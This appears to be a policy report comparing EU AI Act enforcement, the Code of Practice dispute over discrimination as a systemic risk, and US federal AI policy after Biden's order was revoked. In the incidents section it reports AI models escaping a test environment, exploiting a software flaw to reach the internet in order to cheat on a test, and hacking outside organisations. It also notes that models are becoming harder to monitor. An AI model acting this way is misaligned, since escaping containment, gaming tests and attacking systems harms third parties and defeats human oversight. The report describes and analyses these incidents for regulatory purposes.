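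Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, described the requests as the first use of the new powers. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Virkkunen did not name the recipients. In October she said they had gone to developers of the most advanced models around the world and covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

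The reported subjects do not include discrimination, although the Commission's August announcement listed threats to fundamental rights among the systemic risks that developers must address. The full questions are not public and may cover rights. The early emphasis on security is understandable given the events of the weeks before.

### Incidents during testing

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the models exploited an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet so they could cheat on the test. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations.

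These are the loss of control and cyberattacks that safety advocates had warned about, but they do not clearly fit the Act's list of serious incidents, which does not mention cyberattacks. An attack might still qualify if it seriously damaged property or exposed personal data in breach of EU law. According to a Euractiv headline, OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack under the Act, so the company does not seem to have relied on a narrow reading of the list.

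Asked about the incidents in September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers had to get their models under control and that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. Regnier also called the AI Act "fully enforced", which was wrong for the Act as a whole, since most of its high-risk duties did not yet apply.

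OpenAI and Anthropic had both given the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relays Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). On 9 October, the news agency dpa-AFX also reported in *KI-Angriffe* (2026) that the Commission had demanded information from the two companies.

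Whether the Act covers the incidents is disputed. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before a company places it on the market, and lawyers argued in October that this put the tests outside the Commission's authority. The exclusion does not apply to testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an escape from a laboratory hardly fits that definition.

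The Commission has better arguments. The exclusion covers only work done before a model's release, so it would not exempt further tests of a model already on sale. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was the company's flagship, Sol. If OpenAI had already placed Sol on the EU market, the exclusion should not apply to it. Article 55 also requires developers to assess risks from a model's "development", a word that would have little effect if all work before release were exempt. But the exclusion would be much harder to overcome for a model that its developer never released.

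EU lawmakers exempted research to protect innovation, but a model that can break out of a test environment can harm others before anyone sells it. Biden's order would have avoided this problem because its reporting duty covered models in training.

In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions. It asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. Uuk reports that it also asked about claims that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The questions about changed practices matter for any later case because the Commission could compare a company's answers with its own findings if it evaluates the model.

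### Checking what developers report

The AI Office depends heavily on developers' own accounts. A developer calculates its training compute, decides whether it must notify the Commission, tests its model and judges whether its safeguards work. Carey argues that the Act thereby leaves private companies to decide much of what systemic risk means.

Three non-profit organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, raised a similar concern in an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026. Two members of the European Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. They asked the EU to develop the capacity to verify companies' claims about matters such as compute and test results. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or the removal of a model from the market.

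The Commission already has most of the legal powers it would need. It can repeat a company's safety tests on the model itself. It could also check a compute estimate against the training time and energy consumption that developers must document, since a large discrepancy would be hard to explain. But these checks require people with rare skills, and Stan puts the staff of the evaluations unit at 36. The 60 members of the Scientific Panel and a lead scientific adviser from the University of Oxford can help, but they advise the Office and do not replace permanent staff.

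By 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no fines and no orders to change or withdraw a model under these rules. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), a spokesperson replied that the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the answers. If the Commission opens proceedings, it must send each company its preliminary findings and allow at least three weeks for a reply before it can impose a fine.

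## The dispute over whether discrimination counts as a systemic risk

The AI Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights but does not settle whether a model that consistently marks down women's job applications poses such a risk. The experts who wrote the Code of Practice put discrimination on their main list of systemic risks in November 2024, then moved it to an optional list in March 2025. Under the final text of July 2025, developers who sign the Code must consider discrimination but may conclude that it is not a systemic risk.

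### What the Code is for and who wrote it

Article 56 of the Act tells the AI Office to encourage and facilitate codes of practice. The CSIS think-tank analysis *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* explains that the Code sets out how developers can meet their duties under Articles 53 and 55. The Code must also identify the type and nature of systemic risks in the EU, in what the EU AI Act's *Recital 116* (2024) calls a "risk taxonomy". Because the Act defines systemic risk only in general terms, the Code's drafters had to specify which harms developers should look for.

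The Code cannot change the Act's definition of systemic risk, which also binds companies that do not sign the Code. The AI Office made this point in a note in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and suggested that the list of risks might belong in the Office's own guidelines instead. Following the Code also does not create a presumption of compliance. If the EU's Court of Justice read the definition more broadly than the Code does, a company could therefore follow the Code and still breach Article 55.

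The AI Office chose independent chairs and vice-chairs to write the text. Three of their four working groups dealt with systemic risk. Matthias Samwald chaired the group on assessing that risk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the group on company governance. According to Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), more than 1,400 stakeholders took part. They sent 427 submissions to the opening consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

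The chairs also held separate workshops for the companies that build the models. Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, report a complaint from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory that industry had privileged access. They add that experts in the working groups noticed the process become less transparent around the time of the third draft, which moved discrimination off the main list. The timing does not show that lobbying caused the change, and the chairs gave legal reasons for it.

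### From the main list to an optional one

The first draft appeared on 14 November 2024. *EU AI Office publishes a first draft*, a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, lists six systemic risks from the draft, including large-scale discrimination.

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital-rights organisation, wanted a broader description. CDT (2024) asked the chairs to drop the condition that discrimination be "large-scale", because that condition might lead developers to neglect discrimination against small minorities. It also objected to the word "illegal", because it was unclear how discrimination law applied to these models.

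The second draft, of 19 December 2024, kept both words, listing "large-scale, illegal discrimination" as one of five risks that signatories would have had to treat as systemic. It gave two examples: widespread use of a model in high-stakes automated decisions, and companies building products on a model and passing its biases on. Torchio and Goodger mistakenly write that this draft made large-scale discrimination optional. The draft listed privacy infringements, surveillance and child sexual abuse material separately, among its "additional risks for consideration".

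The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (11 March 2025) included only four risks in its main list and made discrimination an example under "Other types of risks for potential consideration in the selection of systemic risks". A signatory would have had to assess discrimination only if it was a foreseeable risk of the model and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

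| Version | Main list of systemic risks | Place of discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; discrimination | Main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of human oversight; manipulation; discrimination | Main list |
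| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; loss of control; manipulation | Optional list |
| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | An example that developers must draw on when they look for other risks |

For each risk on the main list, the third draft required developers to define measurable tiers, including one at which the risk would be unacceptable without safeguards. Developers did not have to define such a tier for discrimination, even if they chose to assess it.

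### The argument for a short list

The chairs relied on the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" in the Act's definition of systemic risk, which refer to capabilities at the level of the most advanced models. On a narrow reading, these words exclude any harm that weaker models also cause. This reading excludes discrimination, because simple CV-screening software can discriminate, but includes the risk of a model helping a novice make a biological weapon, which far fewer systems could do.

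In the third draft, the chairs explained that they had sharpened the list to fit this condition. They called the removed risks serious but thought other laws dealt with them better. They named the Act's own rules on AI systems and three other EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act, which covers online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act, which restrains the largest digital companies.

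The chairs repeated the narrow reading in a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which covers systemic risk in the final Code. They had written the chapter for only about 5 to 15 companies, but feared that the compute threshold of 10^25 operations would cover hundreds of models within a few years. They asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the most advanced capabilities.

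There was also a practical argument that discrimination in hiring depends partly on how the employer uses the tool, and the developer of the underlying model may never see that use. The employer, or the company that builds the tool, can test it on real job applications.

*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a submission in the German parliament's lobbying register, extended this reasoning and asked the chairs to remove harmful manipulation from the main list too. It argued that manipulation is not specific to high-impact capabilities, depends on how companies build a model into a product, and already falls under one of the Act's bans. The chairs kept manipulation on the list, but the first two objections apply to it about as well as to discrimination, so the definition alone does not explain why the chairs treated the two differently.

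### The objections of March 2025

Seven members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice worries former AI* reports their alarm that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "suddenly entirely voluntary". The negotiators knew what they had intended, but their letter carries little legal weight because courts interpret the text that legislators had adopted months earlier.

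Civil-society organisations then sent Virkkunen their own letter, which appears in CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning*. The signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 and the children's-rights group 5Rights. The Future Society and Pour Demain, which work mainly on the risks of advanced AI, also signed, so the dispute did not simply set rights advocates against safety advocates.

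Critics objected that developers would choose which rights risks to examine and that outside assessors would check only those risks. They also rejected the idea that discrimination arises only in finished products, because a developer's training and fine-tuning can introduce bias into a model before anyone builds on it.

The consumer organisation BEUC made the list of risks one of two main points in its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025). Hugging Face also objected to the selected risks.

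CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) gives the fullest legal reply. Recital 110, in the Act's explanatory preamble, lists harmful bias and discrimination among the risks that international approaches have identified. It also says that systemic risk increases with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. On CDT's reading, a familiar harm can therefore become systemic when thousands of companies build on the same biased model.

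CDT supported its position with two other provisions of the Act. One requires breaches of rights law to be reported as serious incidents, and the other lets the Commission write its own specifications if European standards neglect fundamental rights. CDT found it odd that neglecting fundamental rights could justify rejecting a standard but not a code of practice.

### Testing the two readings

The grammar of the definition supports the chairs' position. Reach is one way to meet the condition about effects on the EU market, but it cannot satisfy the separate condition about capabilities. That condition would mean almost nothing if any widely used model could meet it.

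Recital 110 is better evidence for CDT. It mentions discrimination alongside cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, which the chairs accepted as systemic risks. The legislators evidently thought discrimination by a general-purpose model could be a systemic risk too. But a recital can help interpret an article and cannot override it. Recital 110 also does not make every biased model a systemic risk.

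If "specific to" means "found only in", the narrow reading would exclude cyberattacks too, because weaker models and ordinary software also help attackers. The Code avoids this problem by limiting the risk to "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", which require more capable tools.

Some discrimination can also be described as a risk that depends on advanced capabilities. Few employers would have trusted a language model from 2020 to run their recruitment, from writing the advertisement to choosing whom to hire. If thousands of employers gave that work to one highly capable model, a single bias could exclude the same people from much of the labour market. Weaker software can discriminate too, but employers would not give it so much control over hiring.

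CDT also cites research in which larger models processed African-American English better but showed more prejudice against it. This suggests that developers cannot assume a more capable model will be fairer. However, the finding does not meet the narrowest version of the test, because a prejudice that grows with model size may already exist in smaller models.

The most convincing reading falls between the two positions. Discrimination can be a systemic risk but is not automatically one, and a developer cannot rule it out just because simpler software also discriminates. The developer has to examine what its model can do, how many decisions people are likely to delegate to it, and whether the model's biases could spread through many products.

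### Do other laws fill the gap?

The case for a short list also depends on the chairs' claim that other laws deal better with discrimination. CDT examined each law the chairs named.

The AI Act's high-risk rules apply to systems, and many products built on a general-purpose model are not high-risk. For example, a landlord might use a chatbot to rank prospective tenants by the tone of their emails. The Act does not list tenant screening as a high-risk use, so those rules do not require anyone to test the chatbot for bias unless it also assesses creditworthiness.

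Even a high-risk tool may have a bias from its underlying model that the tool's developer cannot remove. CDT points out that the developer has a duty to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce, which may exclude a flaw in the model. The third draft required model developers to document how they looked for bias in their data, but not to share this with the companies building on the model.

CDT goes too far in saying that the Act's rules on data apply only if the same company develops both the model and the high-risk system. A company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model still has to examine its own testing data for bias. It may find bias in the model that way, but it will often need the model's developer to fix it.

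The other EU laws have their own limits:

- **GDPR:** it covers personal data, but whether a particular AI model contains such data has to be decided case by case.
- **Digital Services Act:** its duty to assess risks to fundamental rights covers only online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A model developer without such a service has no such duty.
- **Digital Markets Act:** it binds only companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers", and does not require them to assess risks to fundamental rights.

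Postponing most high-risk rules to December 2027 has further weakened the chairs' argument. The Commission can enforce the systemic-risk duties from August 2026, 16 months before most of the high-risk rules that the chairs relied on take effect.

### What the final Code requires

In the final text, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, Appendix 1.1 names five types of risk that signatories must consider: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The text has no optional list. Signatories "will draw upon" a list of examples, which includes "freedom of expression and information, non-discrimination, privacy and the protection of personal data".

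A developer therefore has to consider discrimination when it compiles its list of possible risks. It then examines each risk's nature and sources to decide whether it is systemic. Appendix 1.2 gives three essential characteristics of a systemic risk, and the first repeats the disputed condition that the risk is "specific to high-impact capabilities". The other two are a significant impact on the EU market and the possibility that this impact will spread at scale. A developer that favours the narrow reading can still drop discrimination at this point.

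But before releasing a model, a signatory must report to the AI Office how it identified systemic risks of all five types. The Office can then see whether the signatory looked at evidence of bias or dismissed the subject in a sentence.

If the developer decides that its model's bias is a systemic risk, it must:

1. write scenarios showing how the harm could occur;
2. gather evidence, including from state-of-the-art tests of the model, and estimate the probability and severity of harm;
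3. decide whether the risk is acceptable under criteria it has set and justified, with a safety margin;
4. if the risk is not acceptable, reduce it and assess it again before going ahead, and withhold, restrict or withdraw the model if necessary;
5. keep monitoring the risk after release.

Appendix 1.4 lists the four risks that developers must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. For each, developers must define measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities. For discrimination, they may use other criteria if tiers are unsuitable. This flexibility is reasonable because a model's tendency to treat groups differently is not a capability that increases in steps. But the flexibility also makes it harder to compare developers or to show that one has crossed its own limit.

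The final version of the Code still separates the four risks that every signatory must assess from those that a developer may find not to be systemic. Torchio and Goodger, however, write that it no longer distinguishes between systemic risks, and they welcome it for that reason. They also want the AI Office to add discrimination explicitly when it reviews the Code, by 2027 at the latest.

Some discrimination falls under the four risks. The description of harmful manipulation includes "exploitation based on protected characteristics", which could cover a model that sends misleading messages to members of a religious minority to stop them voting. It would not cover a model that gives them lower scores when they apply for a job.

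A developer must report incidents whether or not it has classed discrimination as a systemic risk. If a signatory learns that its model's involvement led to a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, it must send the AI Office an initial report within 15 days. For a serious cybersecurity breach the deadline is five days, which may explain why OpenAI, a signatory, notified the EU of the Hugging Face hack.

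### Who signed, and what they publish

The European Commission (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the companies that had signed by August 2025. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

Meta refused to sign the Code, as the Georgetown University research centre CSET (2025) reports. It still has to comply with Article 55, but the Code's list of risks does not bind it. In principle, Meta could take a narrower or broader view of systemic risk than the Code's and defend it to the Commission.

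Signatories had another incentive besides a clearer route to compliance. Gil Gasiola quotes a Commission promise that, for one year, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not fully implemented the Code as acting in good faith. That year ended in August 2026.

There is little public evidence that companies treat discrimination as a systemic risk. The civil-society organisations looked at the safety frameworks that the chairs had cited as existing industry practice. They found that only one aimed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully, and that Meta's and Google's left out bias and discrimination. These frameworks predate the final Code, so they show what companies did before they had to consider the subject. They also suggest that a list modelled on industry practice would have left discrimination out.

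Companies test their models for bias. In 2025 Anthropic published Claude Opus 4's results on BBQ, a set of questions that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes about people, and OpenAI published GPT-5's. But OpenAI's framework for severe risks, revised in April 2025, tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, so a poor result on BBQ would not have triggered the safeguards it required for those dangers.

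Outsiders may never learn how developers apply the Code to discrimination. Signatories send their full model reports to the AI Office but have to publish summaries only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. A developer that has decided discrimination is not a systemic risk can therefore leave its reasons out of the public version. The rights groups that fought over the list would then have to rely on the AI Office to challenge that decision.

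## The revocation of the US order and what outlasted it

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump signed Executive Order 14148, which revoked 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. The AI order was 59th on the list. Trump's order, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025), attacks diversity programmes, border policy and climate rules in its opening section but gives no reason specific to AI. A single line revokes the whole AI order, including its provisions on discrimination and model testing.

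### What ended at once and what did not

The revocation ended the order's standing instructions. Commerce was no longer under presidential direction to collect reports from AI developers, the interim compute thresholds lapsed, and the White House AI Council lost its mandate. The list of revoked orders also included a February 2023 order on racial equity, which had supported the civil-rights directives by telling agencies to protect the public from "algorithmic discrimination".

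Revoking the order did not undo work that agencies had already finished. The Justice Department had published its report on AI in criminal justice in December 2024, though nobody now had instructions to act on it. Guidance, memoranda and regulations stayed in place until an agency withdrew them. Order 14148 therefore directed the heads of the White House's Domestic Policy Council and National Economic Council to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to rescind, replace or amend it "as appropriate".

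In a March 2025 letter to Congress, Trump confirmed that the national emergency over cyberattacks remained in effect. Biden had used that emergency as a legal basis for the proposed duties on cloud providers. Order 14148 also left in place an order on identity checks for foreign cloud customers, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term.

Order 14179 followed on 23 January. Its official text in the Federal Register, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), required Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security to review actions taken under Biden's AI order and identify any that might hinder American dominance in AI. According to the American Immigration Lawyers Association (AILA), agencies then had to suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so. The option of proposing a change matters for regulations, which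 an agency usually cannot repeal without first inviting public comment. AILA was initially unsure whether the review would affect the visa policies that Biden's order had encouraged for AI specialists.

The order gave OMB 60 days to revise its two memoranda on federal AI, one on use and one on purchasing.

### The new rules for the government's own AI

OMB replaced memorandum M-24-10 with M-25-21 on 3 April 2025, ten days late. The new memorandum binds agencies as the old one did and rests on the same two Acts of Congress. In place of Biden's order, OMB cited Order 14179 and an order on trustworthy government AI that Trump had signed in December 2020.

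M-25-21 merges the "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" categories into one, "high-impact AI". The old categories overlapped and neither ranked above the other, although the consultancy ML Strategies (2025) describes the merger as the end of a multi-tiered system. The new category still covers AI whose output is the basis for decisions about civil rights, privacy, health and safety, or access to housing, credit, employment and education.

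The larger changes are in what agencies must do:

| | M-24-10, March 2024 | M-25-21, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Required | Kept |
| Impact assessment, with independent review | Required | Kept |
| Monitoring during use | Required | Kept |
| Operator training and human oversight | Required | Kept |
| Human review or appeal | Where practicable | Kept, when appropriate |
| Consultation | Affected communities | End users and the public, when appropriate |
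| Testing for disparities between demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Notice of an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Choice of a human alternative | Where practicable | Dropped |
| Stopping non-compliant AI | Required | Kept |
| Deadline for the practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

Chief AI Officers can still grant waivers. Agencies must publish those waivers with a justification, according to the law firm Hunton's summary, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. M-25-21 also exempts small, temporary pilot projects from the minimum practices if the officer certifies them. The new deadline gave agencies a year before OMB required them to have the practices in place.

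The wording on discrimination became much more general. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, by the law firm Wiley, quotes the new guidance's aim of protecting civil rights and acting "to mitigate any unlawful discrimination". The earlier memo, M-24-10, had also told agencies to look for discrimination by comparing a system's performance across demographic groups.

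In the earlier example, a fraud-detection tool wrongly flags 2% of honest claimants in one racial group and 6% in another. Under M-25-21, the agency must still test whether the tool works and consider its effect on civil rights. But it can do both without comparing the groups, and an overall error rate would not show the difference between them. The claimant can still ask for human review where the agency considers it appropriate, but this helps less if the agency never explains that it used a model to make the decision.

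Dropping the comparison is also in tension with the AI in Government Act's requirement for best practices on discriminatory impact. A general reference to unlawful discrimination does not identify a practice, though it may satisfy a lenient reading of the statute.

*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) calls documents of this type "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into structures and procedures. M-24-10's successor kept most of its structures: the Chief AI Officers, the public inventories, the written waivers and the duty to stop. A future OMB director could restore the disparity test by adding it to a system that agencies already run.

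In July 2025 Trump addressed a different kind of bias by ordering federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as the main ideology to keep out.

### Guidance and the order against disparate impact

The labour department had published its guidance on AI in hiring by federal contractors in April 2024. The guidance drew mainly on Executive Order 11246, which President Lyndon Johnson signed in 1965 to ban discrimination by contractors. Trump revoked Johnson's order on 21 January 2025, which removed most of the department's reason to examine contractors' hiring software. Contractors still had to obey the Civil Rights Act, like other employers.

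HUD's guidance on tenant screening and housing advertisements kept its legal basis because it rested on a statute, the Fair Housing Act. However, much of it explained how software could break the law without any intent to discriminate. On 23 April 2025 Trump signed an order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, that made it federal policy to eliminate this kind of liability, known as disparate-impact liability, "to the maximum degree possible". The order told every agency to give low priority to enforcing such rules, and it named the Fair Housing Act and Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act. HUD therefore had instructions to give low priority to the type of case that much of its guidance described.

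The order doesn't mention AI, but it especially weakens discrimination cases involving AI, because intent is hard to prove when software scores people. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025.

How much protection remained depended on the statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and the Supreme Court accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015. Trump could change neither, so people can still sue under both laws without the government's help. In May 2025, a month after the order, a federal judge in California allowed a nationwide collective action to proceed against Workday, which sells personnel systems. The plaintiffs claim that its screening software disadvantaged applicants aged 40 and over.

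Title VI, which bans discrimination in programmes that receive federal money, is weaker. Its rule on disparate impact exists only in agency regulations, and the Supreme Court decided in 2001 that private individuals cannot sue to enforce it. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own Title VI regulations on disparate impact. To bring a federal race discrimination case under Title VI, a person harmed by a biased risk score at a police department that the Justice Department funds, for example, would now have to show that the discrimination was intentional.

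The health department's rule stayed in effect, and hospitals and insurers had to start complying with its provision on patient-care decision tools in May 2025, more than three months after Biden's order ended.

### The challenge to state laws

As federal enforcement declined, state law became more important, and the administration targeted it next. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered too burdensome, and officials to withhold some broadband funding from states with those laws.

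The order singled out Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, arguing that it might force models to produce false results to avoid different outcomes for protected groups. It asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when a state law that requires changes to "truthful outputs" conflicts with the federal ban on deceptive business practices. Under the order's reasoning, federal law would then override the state law.

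This theory has weak points. A hiring score predicts how someone will perform, and correcting a biased prediction may make it more accurate. Colorado's law as passed in 2024 also required companies to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination, and did not prescribe what a model must output. The commission's view would not displace a state law either, since only Congress or the courts can do that. But the threat of a lawsuit or lost funding can discourage legislators long before a judge rules.

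State laws had also preserved part of the order's other half, which dealt with the most capable models. A California law in effect since January 2026 requires developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's order, to report critical safety incidents to the state. The largest of these developers must also publish their safety frameworks. Trump's December order made no exception for laws of this kind, so states' rules on the most capable models face the same federal opposition as their rules on discrimination.

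### From safety institute to standards centre

The Commerce Department kept testing models after the reporting duty ended. In November 2023 it had set up an AI Safety Institute within NIST, which took on much of the technical work under Biden's order. The order had not created the institute, so the revocation did not close it. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He asked the center to concentrate on national-security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to look for security flaws in foreign models, and to serve as the industry's main contact in government.

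The institute had signed voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024. Both companies later renegotiated them to match Trump's priorities. *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* (Tom's Hardware) reports that three more developers signed in May 2026, and that the centre had by then completed over 40 assessments, some of unreleased models. The article concludes that every major American developer now takes part, though Meta is not among the five it names.

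The public learns little from these tests. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original agreements did not provide for public transparency on testing. Biden's reporting duty did not provide for it either.

### What developers agree to under Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, his first to deal mainly with the dangers of highly capable models. New models had become much better at finding flaws in software. Trump had postponed an earlier version in May, and Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reports that the signed order cut the period for government review from 90 days to 30.

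The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not itself commit any developer to anything. Section 3 gave several departments 60 days to design a voluntary framework, in which developers can:

- ask the government whether a model under development is a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners";
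- help the government choose the trusted partners that will get early access, to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The 30 days are a maximum, counted back from the release to trusted partners, who may receive a model well before the public does. Government access comes with conditions on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. Nothing in the section may be read as authorising a mandatory licence or clearance for new models.

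The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is "covered" after consulting other officials, based on a classified benchmark of the model's cyber capabilities. The text does not use training compute as a criterion, so a developer cannot calculate in advance whether its model will qualify. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman, head of the Abundance Institute, objects that companies cannot see or contest the benchmark. A company can refuse to hand over its model, but it cannot opt out of the label.

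The benchmark also covers only hacking, one of the four dangers on Biden's interim list for test results. A model that could help a novice make a pathogen but was mediocre at finding software flaws might never qualify as a covered frontier model. CAISI could still test it under a separate agreement.

In early August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others met officials at the White House and accepted the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The administration does not plan to publish it. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) adds that outsiders did not know which "trusted partners" would get early access, or whether these could include foreign governments. Although the order's instructions for designing the framework are public, outsiders cannot check what the companies accepted.

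Even a voluntary framework may be hard to refuse. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists procurement, research funding and export controls among the government's means of pressure. The Congressional Research Service mentions that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A developer deciding whether to join would have had that in mind.

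The Congressional Research Service sees gaps in the framework. Major developers could stay out, officials could define covered models too narrowly, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. Federal systems holding sensitive details of many models would also be an attractive target for hackers.

### An accord and a task force

Pressure on the administration grew after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had hacked other organisations. On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that the companies promised robust internal controls, an independent external auditor to check them, and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data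 centre expansion* (2026) reports that they also promised to work to keep their tools from hacking or accessing systems "in unintended ways".

Trump called the accord "morally binding", conceding that it is not legally binding. Some signatories were already taking some of these steps. Biden's order had let companies report on tests they ran themselves, so an outside auditor could still be an improvement if it is truly independent and someone acts on its findings. The accord names no public authority to act on them, although it says that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations".

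On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force", because he prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports that Clayton will lead it and that it will report to Trump and the White House chief of staff. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) lists the vice president and the defence and Treasury secretaries among the members. The group has 120 days, until 1 February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for.

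Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, is also a member and, according to Ruberry, a joint leader. Biden's order could only encourage the commission to act. But the reported members do not include the Attorney General or the housing and labour secretaries, who all sat on Biden's AI Council. The task force is supposed to consult consumers and public interest groups, so it may hear from civil-rights organisations, but none of its reported members has the job of enforcing the laws those organisations rely on.

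### Bills in Congress

Congress has passed one narrow law on a related harm. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires online platforms to remove them on request. Congress had passed no general law on discrimination by AI or on the most capable models by early December 2026.

The proposals mostly treat fundamental rights and systemic risk separately. The AI Civil Rights Act, reintroduced in 2025, would require evaluation before deployment. Two drafts from 2026 concentrate on AI developers and would override state laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, which a safety group criticised as too weak on the dangers of advanced AI. Stan's *Senate AI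 bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that Senate negotiators went further in September, proposing a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models.

That power would exceed anything in Biden's order. But if the override covered laws like Colorado's, Congress would strengthen control of the most capable models while removing state protections against discrimination.

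### Did oversight of capable models return alone?

Federal oversight of the most capable models did return, but without any matching civil-rights measures. Trump's Order 14409 mentions neither discrimination nor civil rights. In it, Trump told the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, whereas Biden had asked for coordinated enforcement of civil-rights law.

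Oversight has returned in a different form, however. Biden's order required companies to report but left most of the testing to them. Order 14409 lets officials examine a model directly if the developer agrees, and their main concern is hacking. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift from AI safety to AI security. A month with the model may be more useful to the government than a quarterly questionnaire, though companies would have had to answer the questionnaire.

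Part of the civil-rights half of Biden's order survived. A federal agency must stop using high-impact AI that does not meet M-25-21, whereas a developer may decline to give the NSA its model. In December 2026, the binding federal rules that descended from the order therefore covered civil rights, but they did not include the test that would most directly reveal discrimination.

| Provision | Legal basis | Status in December 2026 |
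|---|---|---|
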